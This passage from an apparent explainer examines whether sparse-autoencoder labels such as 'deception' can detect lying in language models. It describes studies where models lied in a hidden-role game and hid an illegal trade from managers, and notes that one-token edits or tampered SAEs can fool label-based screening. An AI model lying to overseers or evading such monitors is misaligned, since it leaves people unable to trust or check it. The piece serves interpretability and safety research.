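Here a is the activation vector, ā is its average over many prompts, and d is the latent's decoder direction. The gradient g measures how the loss on the answer changes with the activation, and a lower loss means a more probable answer. The product is large when the latent's direction is unusually active and moving along it makes the answer more probable. The same gradient can be used for every latent, which matters because these SAEs typically have two million latents. The estimate assumes that the effect grows in proportion to the activation, and it can be badly wrong when the effect doesn't.

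Dupre la Tour and Mossing therefore used it only to choose the 100 latents with the largest difference in δ between misaligned and acceptable answers. They steered with each latent and had GPT-5 grade the results. More of these latents changed the model's behaviour than of the 100 whose activations differed most between the misaligned model and a normal one.

The same latent came top in a second experiment, on a model that too readily endorsed a user's beliefs, and it was the strongest latent for steering towards either fault. GPT-5 described the latent's top-activating examples as long political arguments on policy, government and ideology, but it called the text the model wrote with the latent turned up "provocative, aggressive, and incendiary". Dupre la Tour and Mossing named the latent "provocative", after its effect. If they had labelled it from the activating examples, a search for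 aggression or misalignment would probably have missed it, and someone who turned it up to get political argument would have got violent rhetoric.

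## "Deception" labels tested on lying models

It is easy to tell whether steering towards baseball has worked, because the model either writes about baseball or doesn't. Deception is harder to judge because a model can write about it honestly, for example when summarising a fraud trial, and can deceive someone without using any words related to lying. A latent labelled "deception" may therefore respond to the topic and be unrelated to whether the model is lying.

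### A game that rewards lying

In *The Secret Agenda*, DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025) adapted the party game Secret Hitler, in which players hide which side they are on. Each model received a written record of a game in its sixth round. The record made the model the leader of the Fascists, who would win if the other players elected it president. Two players had just asked whether it was a Liberal or a Fascist, and the model had to reply in a speech. The rules banned lying in speeches, but nobody enforced the ban. Because the record made the model a Fascist, a claim to be a Liberal counted as a lie.

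DeLeeuw and colleagues tested 38 models, and each lied at least once. They ran only 2 to 30 trials per model, so the lying rates are uncertain. Grok 3 had the lowest rate, lying in 2 of 10 trials. The prompt begins with an instruction to play ruthlessly to win, so, as DeLeeuw and colleagues acknowledge, the game can't show whether models would start lying without one.

They then checked whether latents with relevant labels fired during the lies. The SAE was a Gemma Scope dictionary of about 16,000 latents for the chat version of Gemma 2. (They give the model's size as 8B, but Google never released an 8B Gemma 2, so it was presumably 9B.) They searched the dictionary for words such as "deception" and "falsehood" and examined the results on Neuronpedia. Latents labelled "deception and betrayal", "falsehoods in political speech", "deception and manipulation" and "misinformation in news contexts"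 stayed inactive in most of the examples. Only latent 5,665, labelled "secrecy in interactions", fired reliably.

This part of the study is hard to check. DeLeeuw and colleagues report no activation rates, and they don't name the layer, so readers can't use the latents' numbers to find them on Neuronpedia. An appendix describes two of the supposedly inactive latents as "consistently flagged", which may only mean that they kept appearing in the keyword search. The study also makes no comparison with honest speeches. Latent 5,665 might fire on any speech in a game about secret roles, whether or not the speaker is lying.

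The steering test used Llama 3.3 70B, with Goodfire's SAE and labels, in a version of the game about snails and slugs. It covered over 100 hand-picked latents with labels about subjects such as deception, scheming and identity, which were adjusted on a scale from −1 to +1. The model played the slugs' leader and kept claiming to be a snail. It lied with the latent "Tactical deception and misdirection methods" set to either −1 or +1. The same controls did work for a simpler subject, since turning down a latent labelled "Bananas and banana-related concepts" stopped the model from mentioning bananas.

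The main text says that turning down deception latents never produced an honest answer, but an appendix lists some exceptions:

- Turning three latents down to the minimum together occasionally stopped the lying, but the model became barely coherent.
- Turning up "Articles and linking words in formal declarations" led to guilty confessions that read like public apologies.
- Turning up "People falling for deception or trickery" made the model lie in response to prompts that normally got honest answers.

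In the second case, the latent that led the model to tell the truth had a label about grammar, so a search for honesty or deception would have missed it. DeLeeuw and colleagues don't report how many trials they ran per latent, so any of these exceptions could be due to chance.

### Text about lying and the act of lying

Another version of the game has two teams called Truthers and Liars. In one trial, Qwen2.5 72B led the Truthers but falsely told the other players, "I am a Liar". In another, Claude 3.7 Sonnet truthfully said it was aligned with the Liars. A latent that responds to text about lying should fire on both statements. It should stay inactive on "I am a Snail", whether the speaker is an honest snail or a lying slug. That statement is a lie only if the model was assigned the slug role earlier in the prompt.

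A latent for lying would have to combine what the model is saying with what it has read about its role. Such a latent might exist, but an explainer model would struggle to label it from short passages. For example, a 32-token passage containing "I am a Snail" doesn't show that the speaker is a slug. The texts used for labelling are also mostly written by people, so they rarely show the model itself lying.

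So the deception latents may have had accurate labels that describe a subject, but some of the labels could have been wrong. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of a useful latent with a wrong label. The researchers collected 113 tasks that involve sorting texts into two groups, and looked for the single latent in a Gemma 2 9B dictionary that did each task best. GPT-4o then labelled that latent. On a task about recognising a connection with Italy, latent 50,817 reached an AUROC of 0.989, close to perfect, but its label was "names of researchers and scientific authors". Perhaps many of its top-activating examples were citations with Italian surnames.

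DeLeeuw and colleagues think the dictionary used for the game could likewise contain a latent that tracks the model's lies under an unrelated label. They also suggest that the model's lying may depend on computations spread over many latents, in which case no single latent would have the right label.

It's also possible that the model doesn't represent its answer as deceptive. It has been told to play a game in which bluffing is the obvious strategy, so it may represent "I am a Snail" as a good move or as a line spoken in character.

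The results don't distinguish between these explanations. The rules of the game mention deception and lying several times, so a latent for text about deception should fire while the model reads them. If DeLeeuw and colleagues measured activations over the whole prompt, the inactive latents probably had wrong labels. But the labels could still be accurate if they measured only the model's speech. They don't report which tokens they used. The steering test doesn't distinguish between the explanations either, since it would fail in all of these cases.

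Some fairly simple measurements would help:

1. Run the labelled latents on news reports about fraud. If they stay inactive there too, the labels are wrong.
2. Compare every latent in the dictionary on lies and honest answers. If one separates them in new games as well, the dictionary has a useful latent that the keyword search missed.
3. If no latent does, train a classifier on the model's full activation vectors. If the classifier succeeds, the model has the information but the SAE doesn't isolate it in one latent. If it fails, the model may not be representing its answer as a lie.

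### What separated the insider traders

In a separate experiment, DeLeeuw and colleagues made a measurement similar to the second one, but on a different task. They wrote 149 prompts based on an earlier study in which GPT-4, acting as a stock trader, used an illegal tip and hid this from its managers. They gave the prompts to a compressed version of Llama 70B and used fixed rules to sort its answers. "Engagement" meant the model made the trade, "helpful" meant it found the trade but didn't make it, and everything else, which was most of the answers, counted as refusal.

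They analysed the answers with two Goodfire SAEs, one for an 8B Llama model and one for a 70B model, each with about 65,000 latents according to the paper. They plotted the answers in two dimensions using all the latents and ignoring their labels, with t-SNE, which places similar items close together. Engagement and refusal answers formed visibly separate clusters with both SAEs. They also ranked the latents by how much their average activation differed between the two groups.

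The abstract describes this as separating deceptive from compliant responses, but the rules recorded only whether the model traded. In the GPT-4 study, the deception came afterwards, when the model reported to its managers. A model that makes an illegal trade and openly reports it has not deceived anyone.

The clusters may also reflect what the answers look like. For the 8B model, the latents that differed most included "Quantity fields in structured data" and "Trade execution code patterns". If the activations covered the answers, such latents would fire on any order to buy a number of shares, legal or not. Kantamneni and colleagues found a clear case of this problem. One latent separated ChatGPT's writing from human writing with an AUROC of 0.82, but it fired mainly on punctuation, and the ChatGPT texts in that dataset were more likely to end with a full stop.

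With so many latents and so few answers, some differences would also arise by chance. Even if all 65,000 latents were unrelated to the answers, about 4 (65,000 × 0.00006) would be expected to differ between the groups by more than four standard errors. The finance labels make chance alone an unlikely explanation, but a test on new answers would have been more convincing. The larger SAE may also have been trained on a different model from the one that wrote the answers. The paper's references list Llama 3.1 70B as the model that wrote them, while Goodfire trained the SAE on Llama 3.3 70B.

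DeLeeuw and colleagues conclude that SAEs may work better for structured tasks such as checking trades than for detecting lies in a social game. However, the two experiments used different tasks, models and methods, and the game experiment never tested unlabelled activations, so comparing them can't show that the labels caused the failure in the game. The work is also an unrefereed preprint by four independent researchers without a computing budget. Its evidence is still reason enough not to use a "deception" label as a lie detector without further testing.

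### "Deception" labels as evidence of honesty

Berg, de Lucena and Rosenblatt (2025) based a positive claim on the same kind of label. In *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing*, they asked models to focus on their own act of focusing, then asked about their experience. GPT, Claude and Gemini models often described having one. To test whether such answers were role-play, the researchers used Llama 3.3 70B with Goodfire's SAE and picked latents with labels about deception and role-play. They then asked the model whether it was conscious and told it to answer as honestly as possible.

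In each trial, they steered two to four of these latents up or down together. The table shows the results and those of their other tests with the same latents.

| Test | Trials per setting | Latents turned down | Latents turned up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says it is conscious, after the self-focus prompt | 50 | 96% | 16% |
| Reports experience, after each of three control prompts | 20 | 0% | 0% |
| Truthful answers on TruthfulQA | 817 questions | 44% | 20% |
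| Toxic text, rated from 1 to 5 | 20 | 1.00 | 2.05 |
| Political bias, rated from 1 to 5 | 20 | 1.35 | 1.90 |
| Violent text, rated from 1 to 5 | 20 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

If a model is only playing a part when it claims to be conscious, turning up role-play and deception should produce more such claims, but Berg and colleagues saw fewer. They argue that this result, taken at face value, implies that the model may be role-playing when it denies having experience, though they don't claim that it is conscious.

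The argument depends on the labels being accurate. If the latents affect something other than deception, the steering result is not evidence of whether the denials are honest. An undated Effective Altruism Forum post, *the state of ai consciousness research*, lists the finding as "Self-reports that strengthen when deception is suppressed". A reader of that summary wouldn't know that "deception" refers to the labels on a few latents.

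Berg and colleagues tested the labels on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. In 28 of 29 categories, the model answered more truthfully with the latents turned down than with them turned up. This is better validation than most uses of labels get, but it has two weaknesses. A model can repeat a misconception because it is mistaken, so the benchmark measures accuracy at least as much as honesty. The test also didn't compare either setting with the unsteered model, so the difference may come entirely from turning the latents up making the answers worse.

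The idea that turning down a latent suppresses deception also needs the latent to be active in the first place. If a latent's activation is z and steering adds s times its decoder direction d, its total contribution becomes

(z + s) · d

Steering with s = −2 removes the latent's contribution when z is 2, but when z is 0 it pushes the model in the opposite direction, −2d. The latent's label doesn't describe that direction, because an SAE latent never has a negative activation. Berg and colleagues don't report whether their latents were active when the unsteered model denied being conscious. In the Gemma test, most of the latents labelled as deception were inactive even while the model was lying.

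Both studies tested a latent labeled "Tactical deception and misdirection methods". It is one of six latents for which Berg and colleagues show individual results, and turning it down made the model more likely to say that it was conscious. In the game, turning down a latent with this label to −1 didn't stop the model from lying about being a snail. Neither paper gives the latent's number, but both used Goodfire's labels for Llama 3.3 70B, so it is probably the same one. If turning it down made the model generally more honest, one would expect at least some confessions in the game. But the instruction to win ruthlessly may have outweighed the effect of changing one latent, and −1 is outside the range that Berg and colleagues considered stable.

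### Honesty or compliance?

Companies train their chat models to deny being conscious, and Kaiser and Enderby (2026) suggest in *No Reliable Evidence of Self-Reported Sentience in Small Large Language Models* that the latents may instead track compliance with this training. On this reading, turning the latents down may lead the model to believe that it is conscious, rather than reveal a belief it already held.

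Berg and colleagues anticipated a similar objection. They argue that if the latents controlled compliance in general, turning them down should also bring out other things the model was trained to avoid. The ratings for violent and toxic text show that it did not. Toxicity even rose when they turned the latents up, the opposite of what more compliance should produce. They also point out that the latents had no effect after the control prompts, one of which asked for ideas about consciousness.

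This is a good answer to the claim that the latents control compliance with training as a whole. It is a weaker answer to the narrower claim that they affect only the trained denial of consciousness, which could be separate from the training against toxic text. In an appendix, Berg and colleagues describe the answers with the latents turned up as "compliance-oriented disclaimers". They accept that they can't rule out a partial reversal of the training, and say that settling the question would require testing base models, which have not had this training.

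Kaiser and Enderby tested the denials with classifiers instead of labelled latents. They trained the classifiers on a model's activations to recognise whether the true answer to a question is yes, using questions with known answers, such as whether humans can get bruises. In some training examples they ordered the model to always say yes or always say no, so that the classifiers would learn the true answer and not just the model's reply. They then asked the model 51 questions about consciousness.

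For Llama 3.1 70B, the average probability of a yes was 0.96 for questions about humans and 0.23 for questions about the model itself. The main classifier gave 0.98 and 0.21, so it gave no sign that the model was hiding a different belief. When Kaiser and Enderby told another model, Qwen3 32B, to always say yes, it claimed to be conscious, but the classifier's average stayed below 0.35. Two other types of classifier followed the model's replies much more closely, and they consider these less reliable.

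These results don't directly contradict the steering experiment, because Kaiser and Enderby didn't use its self-focus prompt. They call their work preliminary and plan to add that prompt. Their classifier may also have learned to recognise the standard answer that models are trained to give, which would be "no" for questions about their own consciousness.

### Steering at random for comparison

Neither Berg and colleagues nor DeLeeuw and colleagues report steering with random latents. Without that comparison, a large difference between turning latents up and down shows that steering had an effect, but not that the effect is related to deception.

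Steering a model in a random direction can noticeably change how deceptive its answers are rated. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) took steering directions from a model's activations when it deceived, rather than from labelled latents. A judge model then rated how deceptive the steered answers were. For deception by omission, the unsteered score was 49.7. Steering against six random directions at the strongest setting gave scores between 40.2 and 63.8. One of the deception directions lowered the score to 14.2, well below that range, so the drop was probably specific to that direction.

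The same experiments show that steering against a deception direction can increase deception. Without steering, the model scored 6.2 for made-up answers. Steering against a direction from the model's spontaneous lies lowered this to 2.3 at a strength of 0.5, but raised it to 20.4 at a strength of 1, with no real loss of coherence. At a strength of 1, random directions gave scores between 4.1 and 10.5. A study that tried only one strength could have concluded that the direction promotes lying or that it prevents lying, depending on the strength chosen.

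Latents with different labels can also have similar effects. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) steered GPT-OSS-20b, an open OpenAI model, with latents related to scheming, and the model showed more awareness that it was being evaluated. Steering with latents related to sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear, raised this awareness by a similar amount. The first result alone might have suggested that scheming was responsible.

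*Transcoders for Investigating Deception in Language Models* (2026) uses a control that would suit both of the earlier studies. For each group of deception latents, it draws random groups of the same size from the rest of the dictionary, steers with them in the same way, and checks whether the deception group's effect stands out from theirs. Berg and colleagues could do this with random groups of two to four latents from Goodfire's SAE. If many of these groups also moved the answers from 16% to 96%, the result would not depend on choosing latents labeled as deception. If hardly any did, the chosen latents would have an unusual effect on the model's answers about consciousness, but "deception" might still be the wrong label for them.

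## What retraining does to a label

Berg and colleagues steered latents from one SAE, which Goodfire trained from one set of random starting weights. Training from another set might have produced close copies of those latents or quite different ones. Even a label that fits its latent perfectly doesn't show which would happen. To find out, someone has to retrain the SAE from different starting weights and compare the two dictionaries.

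### The same data with a different seed

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, compared SAEs that differed only in their random seed, the number that determines the starting weights. All of them saw the same text in the same order. A latent's number means nothing outside its own dictionary, so Paulo and Belrose first had to pair up the latents:

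1. Measure the cosine similarity between every decoder direction in one SAE and every decoder direction in the other.
2. Give each latent exactly one partner, choosing the pairs that make the average similarity as high as possible. (The Hungarian algorithm does this efficiently.)
3. Repeat both steps with the encoder weights.
4. Count a latent as shared if it gets the same partner both times and both similarities are at least 0.7.

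In an SAE with roughly 33,000 latents for Pythia 160M, 42% of the latents passed this test. In an SAE with 131,000 latents for Llama 3 8B, only 30% did. A blog post on the same question from EleutherAI, where both researchers work, reports about 53%, so the share varies considerably with the set-up. The exact cut-off matters less, because the pairs fell into two distinct groups, close matches and nearly unrelated latents.

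Paulo and Belrose then trained seven more SAEs for Pythia, and about 35% of latents still appeared in only one of the nine. If every latent had the same 42% chance of recurring in each new run, the share that failed to recur in all eight others would be

0.58⁸ ≈ 1.3%

The real share is far higher, so latents must differ greatly in how likely they are to recur. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* measured this likelihood for each latent by training 96 SAEs on GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents. About 52% of latents reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% reappeared in at most 5%. The 10% is lower than the 35% from Pythia partly because this study compared only decoder directions, which makes it easier for latents to match.

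Paulo and Belrose found that the overlap between runs increased with longer training and decreased with larger dictionaries and more active latents per token. The effect of size is a concern for feature browsers, which host dictionaries much larger than the ones in the GPT-2 study. Google DeepMind told Paulo and Belrose that it had started every Gemma Scope SAE from the same seed, so researchers can't use those SAEs to measure how large the problem is for that collection. Similar latents in neighbouring layers of Gemma Scope may also be similar partly because of their common starting point.

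### Good labels on latents that don't come back

One might hope that only the badly labelled latents disappear. Paulo and Belrose (2026), in the conference version of their paper, had Llama 3.1 70B label every latent in two of the Pythia SAEs and tested the labels by detection. Latents that recurred in more runs had better scores on average, but many latents without a counterpart also scored well. These are some of the pairs they list, with shortened labels:

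| Similarity of the pair | Label in the first SAE | Score | Label in the second SAE | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | Country names in US Supreme Court citations | 0.87 | Characters inside a longer word | 0.56 |
| 0.27 | "The" and other words common in legal text | 0.91 | Punctuation or short words between clauses | 0.46 |
| 0.75 | Percent signs | 0.95 | Percent signs | 0.97 |
| 0.97 | Adverbs of frequency, such as "often" | 0.94 | Adverbs of frequency, such as "often" | 0.99 |

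The first two rows were chosen for their contrast, so the table can't show how common such cases are. But it shows that a latent can have a clear meaning and an accurate label and still be missing from the next run. Someone who had only the second SAE would have no single latent for country names in court citations, and no reason to suspect that another run had produced one.

The wording of a label gives some indication of whether the latent will recur after retraining. In the GPT-2 study, the word "substring" appeared in 39% of labels for latents that almost never recurred and 11% of labels for those that almost always did. For "phrase", the figures were 4% and 32%. Given only the label, GPT-5 could distinguish the two kinds of latent with an accuracy of 0.88. So there is more reason to doubt that a latent would recur if its label describes a fragment of a word than if it describes a grammatical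 construction.

Latents that rarely recur after retraining also seem to matter less to the SAE. These unstable latents fired on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable ones. To allow for this difference, the researchers removed four times as many unstable latents as stable ones. Removing the unstable latents still did much less damage to the reconstructed activations and to GPT-2's predictions than removing the stable ones. A researcher who studies the latents with the largest effects is therefore more likely to be studying ones that recur than a researcher who picks latents by searching the labels.

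### How consistent can SAEs be?

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders*, think the low overlap has made researchers too pessimistic. They argue that developers can raise consistency by choosing suitable designs and settings, and should report it with every new SAE. Their measure, PW-MCC, also pairs the latents one to one, then takes the average similarity of all n pairs:

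PW-MCC = (1/n) Σ |cos(aᵢ, bᵢ)|

Here aᵢ and bᵢ are the decoder directions of the i-th pair. For TopK SAEs, which keep a fixed number of latents active on each token, the reported values are 0.82 on Pythia 160M and 0.79 on Gemma 2 2B.

These results can't be compared directly with the 42%, because they are average similarities and the 42% is the share of latents that passed a cut-off. If ten pairs each have a similarity of 0.8, all ten pass a cut-off of 0.7. If six pairs have a similarity of 1.0 and four have 0.5, the average is still 0.8, but only six pass. An average of 0.82 therefore doesn't mean that 82% of latents recur. Song and colleagues' dictionary for Pythia was also half the size of the one behind the 42%, and they reported the settings that gave each design its highest consistency.

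The studies also differ on which designs are most consistent. In the table below, the first two columns of results come from Song and colleagues, and the last comes from the GPT-2 study.

| SAE design | PW-MCC, Pythia 160M | PW-MCC, Gemma 2 2B | Latents in at least 95% of runs, GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.82 | 0.79 | 50–62% |
| BatchTopK | 0.77 | 0.74 | 52% |
| JumpReLU (used in Gemma Scope) | 0.49 | 0.74 | 60–62% |
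| Matryoshka | 0.63 | 0.58 | not tested |
| Standard (ReLU with a sparsity penalty) | 0.47 | 0.57 | 76–81% |

The standard design ranks last in both columns from Song and colleagues but first in the GPT-2 study. Paulo and Belrose also found it more consistent than TopK. Inactive latents may explain part of the conflict. Many latents in Song and colleagues' standard SAEs rarely fired, which lowered the average, while the GPT-2 study used an extra training term to reactivate inactive latents. Until someone tests the designs with the same training procedure, knowing which design an SAE uses is little help in predicting whether its latents would recur.

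The results on frequency are clearer. In the Pythia TopK SAEs, the rarest latents had an average similarity of 0.51 to their partners, and the most frequent 0.96. Song and colleagues also had a language model label both latents in a sample of pairs and rate how similar the two labels were:

| Similarity of the directions | Pairs | Similarity of the labels (1 to 10) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.07–0.11 | 34 | 1.7 |
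| 0.11–0.20 | 311 | 2.2 |
| 0.20–0.34 | 975 | 3.3 |
| 0.34–0.58 | 1,423 | 4.1 |
| 0.58–1.00 | 13,640 | 8.3 |

Each rating is an average over only 20 pairs, but the trend is steep. When retraining closely reproduces a direction, its label usually recurs too. But finding the same label in two dictionaries is poor evidence that they share a latent, because one label can fit a hundred latents.

Changing the amount of training data can also change the latents. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared SAEs trained on 5 to 50 million tokens with a reference SAE trained on 500 million. For one design on Gemma 2 2B, the 5-million-token SAE reconstructed the model's activations only modestly worse than the reference, but only 2% of its latents passed the test that Paulo and Belrose used. With 50 million tokens, 29% passed. Scores for automatic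 labels did not consistently improve with more data, so a reader could not have told from them how much the latents were still changing.

In one example pair, with a similarity between 0.4 and 0.6, the label in the smaller run was about medical topics, particularly cancer, while the label in the reference run was about mathematical expressions and code. Two of the three example pairs have the same latent number in both dictionaries, which would be very unlikely unless the runs began from the same starting weights. If the seeds had also differed, the overlap might have been even lower.

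### How a larger dictionary can make a label false

Sometimes a latent returns in a new dictionary but no longer fires on everything its label describes. One harmless cause is splitting, in which a larger dictionary replaces a general latent with several specific ones, such as "algebra" and "geometry" in place of "mathematics". *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from Gemma Scope, in which one latent fires on words that start with a lowercase "l" and another on words that start with a capital "L". Each can have a short, accurate label.

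Absorption is harder to notice. Chanin and colleagues looked for latents that track a word's first letter, because the right answer is easy to check. In layer 3 of Gemma 2 2B, latent 6,510 looks like a detector for words that start with S. It fires on most such words but not on "short". Latent 1,085, which responds to "short" in its various spellings, fires instead.

To test whether latent 1,085 had taken over the information about the first letter, the researchers asked the model to name the first letter of "short" and switched off one latent at a time. Switching off latent 1,085 harmed the answer far more than switching off any other. They then removed the "starts with S" component from its decoder direction and repeated the test. Switching the latent off no longer had a significant effect, so that component had been supplying the first-letter information. The component is only about a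 fifth as large as in latent 6,510, but latent 1,085 fires about five times as strongly on "short", so the contribution is about the same.

Training rewards this arrangement. Let s be the direction for "starts with S" and t the direction for "short", both of length 1 and at right angles. On the word "short", the SAE has to rebuild s + t, and it can do so in two ways:

- **Two latents:** one adds s and the other adds t, each with an activation of 1. The activations sum to 2.
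- **One latent:** its direction is (s + t)/√2, and its activation is √2. The sum is about 1.41.

The SAE can reconstruct the vector for "short" exactly with either two latents or one, but using one gives a smaller sparsity penalty. This works only if the "starts with S" latent doesn't activate on "short", so training adjusts that latent's encoder to exclude the word. TopK SAEs have no sparsity penalty, but they also benefit from using one latent instead of two, because another latent can then be active.

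Chanin and colleagues reproduced the effect with artificial data that had four known directions. When the directions appeared independently, the SAE learned one latent for each. When one direction appeared only alongside another, the latent for the more general direction did not fire when both were present.

Suppose a small dictionary has a "starts with S" latent but no latent for "short". The "starts with S" latent fires on every S-word, so its label is true. Someone then trains a larger dictionary on the same model, and it has a "short" latent that absorbs that word, so the "starts with S" latent no longer fires on it. The label "starts with S" is now false for "short", and it becomes false for another word each time a new latent absorbs one. The top-activating examples would not reveal this, because every word in them still starts with S.

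Comparing decoder directions wouldn't reveal it either. In the artificial data, the general latent's decoder direction remained perfect, and only its encoder had a gap. PW-MCC and the GPT-2 study compare only decoder directions, so such a latent could appear unchanged in either. The test by Paulo and Belrose includes the encoder, but a latent that misses a few words could still pass with a similarity of 0.7.

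Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, and more of it in wider and sparser ones. This fits with Tian and colleagues' finding that latents in larger dictionaries respond to fewer new texts of the kind they are supposed to detect. The true rate of absorption is probably higher than Chanin and colleagues measured, because they counted only cases where the general latent did not activate at all and one other latent clearly dominated. They also warn that absorption is most serious for latents meant to track things like bias or deception. A "deception" latent with this problem would miss some kinds of deception, and its label would not show it.

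Absorption probably isn't the main reason dictionaries differ between seeds. Allowing more active latents per token reduces absorption, but Paulo and Belrose found that it also made different runs less alike.

### The same dictionary on a changed model

Retraining a model can also make a label wrong, even if the SAE stays the same. Developers turn a base model, which is trained to continue ordinary text, into a chat model by training it further. A researcher may then use the base model's SAE and labels on the chat model to avoid making new ones.

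An SAE trained on a base model can run on a retrained model's activations as long as the vectors are the right length, but whether its labels still apply depends on how much the retraining has moved those activations. If a token's activation vector changes from h to h + Δ, and w is the latent's row of encoder weights, the sum that determines whether the latent fires changes by w · Δ. For example, if the sum was −0.5 on some word in the base model and w · Δ is 0.7, the latent was inactive on that word but now fires at 0.2, although its own weights are the same. The later layers have changed too, so turning the latent up may have a different effect.

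The LessWrong post *Features of SAEs are universal* tests an extreme case by moving an SAE unchanged between nine separately trained Pythia 70M models. It calls the result "catastrophic" and argues that such models learn the same features, but each in its own rotated set of coordinates. An SAE transfers better from a base model to its chat version, because the chat model starts from the base model's weights and so inherits its coordinates.

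For Gemma Scope 2, Google adapted its existing SAEs to the chat models instead of starting again. This is some indirect evidence that SAEs carry over, since it would be an odd choice if the original SAEs were useless for chat models. But the extra training changes the SAEs, so Google's choice can't show that the original labels are still accurate.

Ahlers, Passon and colleagues (2026), in *Backdooring Sparse Autoencoders*, summarise earlier work as showing that further training can repurpose existing latents in chat models. To check whether this has happened to a particular latent, one can run the same passages through the model before and after the further training, using the same SAE, and compare the tokens on which the latent fires. If these have changed, the latent needs a new label. The SAE could reconstruct the chat model's activations well while using some latents in new ways, so good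 reconstruction is not enough to show that a label still applies.

### What the label refers to

Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up a model's activations, but that researchers shouldn't treat it as a complete list of the units the model uses. Song and colleagues object that high consistency is achievable, though they accept that a consistent dictionary can still misrepresent the model.

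Two SAEs can differ even when both are accurate. Song and colleagues built artificial data from 80 known directions and used it to train SAEs with 160 latents. On average, the learned directions had a similarity of 0.95 to the true ones but only 0.77 to those learned in another run. Because each SAE had more latents than there were true directions, it could represent the same direction in several acceptable ways.

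The GPT-2 study found a related pattern in a real model. The latents that almost never recurred had different directions in every run, but together they covered much the same region of the activation space. Similarly, two people can draw axes at different angles on a sheet of paper, and either set can describe every point on it. In an artificial test with 100 known directions, 20 of which lay in a single plane, SAEs recovered the other 80 in nearly every run, but the latents for the 20 in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. The researchers don't claim that this explains every unstable latent.

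A label therefore describes one latent in one SAE for one version of a model. Within those limits, the label can be accurate and the latent useful for finding passages or steering. The 0.87 score for the label about country names in Supreme Court citations doesn't depend on whether a second SAE has a matching latent. The score is evidence that Pythia's activations contain enough information to pick out those names, but not that Pythia has a separate unit for them, since the second SAE may spread the same information over several latents.

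Researchers who want to make the stronger claim can train the SAE a few more times and report how often the latent reappears. Song and colleagues trained each SAE in less than two days on one graphics processor. In the GPT-2 study, researchers built new dictionaries from the latents that recurred most often across runs. After brief extra training, these dictionaries reconstructed the activations almost as well as an ordinary SAE, so a site could offer dictionaries made mostly of latents likely to reappear.

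## Labels when someone tampers with inputs, dictionaries or labelling

Retraining can make a label wrong by accident, but someone could also mislead readers deliberately by altering the model's input text, the SAE file, or the process that writes the labels. Changing the input text or the SAE's decoder leaves every label unchanged, so comparing labels with their examples would not reveal the tampering.

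### Changing one word

In *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders*, Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2025) measured how much changing or adding one token can alter which latents fire. They used Gemma Scope SAEs for Gemma 2 2B and 9B and a TopK SAE for Llama 3 8B, with dictionaries of about 16,000 to 131,000 latents. Their short texts were harmful instructions, business headlines, film reviews and sentences about the arts. They added "The previous sentence is about" after each text and recorded the latents active at the end, where the model should have represented the text's subject.

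Their main measure is the overlap between the most active latents of two texts. If A and B are the two sets and each contains k latents, then

overlap = |A ∩ B| / k

With 100 latents in each set and 25 in both, the overlap is 25%.

When Li and colleagues chose the new token to do as much damage as possible, the overlap between a text and its altered version fell from 100% to roughly 20–30%. When they paired each text with an unrelated one, the overlap was below 30% (35% for the smaller Gemma model). By this measure, a text with one changed word was about as different from its original as an unrelated text.

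A single change could also make a text's top latents more like those of a particular other text. Changing one word in a request for help with insider trading raised the share of its top latents that also appeared for a question about how analog watches work from 28.7% to 57.9%. Li and colleagues could also switch individual latents on or off, succeeding with over 60% of the latents they selected, and with about 90% when the aim was to switch a latent off. The main exception was latents with the lowest activations, which they could not switch on, probably because many of these never fire.

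These are worst cases. To test more ordinary changes, Li and colleagues had GPT-4.1 mini write 50 versions of each text, each with one word replaced by a synonym. The average overlap with the original was 66% to 73%, depending on the model and dictionary. None of the individual latents they followed switched on or off. The strongest latents therefore seem fairly safe from ordinary rewording, but much of the rest of the list can change.

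More recent studies found that active latents can also change when nobody has designed the input to mislead. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, report that rare latents in a TopK SAE for GPT-2 stayed active in only 58.5% of paraphrases, compared with 95.6% for common latents. Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026), in *Beyond a Bag of Features*, added adjectives to nouns and found that the change in active latents did not match people's judgements of how much the concept had changed.

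### How much did the model itself change?

Li and colleagues conclude that the fragility lies in the SAE, because the changes barely affect the model's own activations. Their evidence comes from simple classifiers trained on those activations to recognise four properties, such as whether a prompt is harmful or a headline is about business. The classifiers were at least 90% accurate on the original texts. When each was tested on 600 altered texts, the share it missed rose by 0 to 4.5 percentage points, depending on the model and property.

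So the activations still contained the general subject of the text, but they may have changed a lot in other ways. Like a latent's encoder, a classifier with weights w responds to a shift Δ in the activation vector only through w · Δ. This is zero for any shift perpendicular to w, however large, and a vector with thousands of dimensions can shift in many such directions. In an appendix, Li and colleagues suggest that small changes to a text can have disproportionate effects on the model's activations. Measuring the length of Δ would show how much of the instability comes from the model.

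Some change in the latents is also appropriate. In one example, a fragment of programming code replaces "Depot" in a headline about Office Depot, so the headline no longer names the company. The synonym test mostly avoids this problem, and its results are much milder.

The list of active latents can mislead a reader even when every label is accurate. Li and colleagues give an example with Neuronpedia's labels where only two of the five strongest latents stayed in the top five after the input was changed. They also picked latents with clear meanings from Neuronpedia, including one that fires on verbs such as "hurled", "fled" and "fell". It stopped firing on "hurled" after they changed an earlier word in the sentence, although its label suggests it should fire there.

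This matters most to people who screen prompts with labelled latents, because a prompt's writer may want to hide its subject. An inactive "fraud" latent would be poor evidence that a prompt has nothing to do with fraud. The classifiers did better, missing at most 2.3 percentage points more of the harmful prompts after the changes. But Li and colleagues chose those changes to disturb the SAE, so the result doesn't show that a classifier would withstand changes aimed at it.

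### An altered decoder with the same labels

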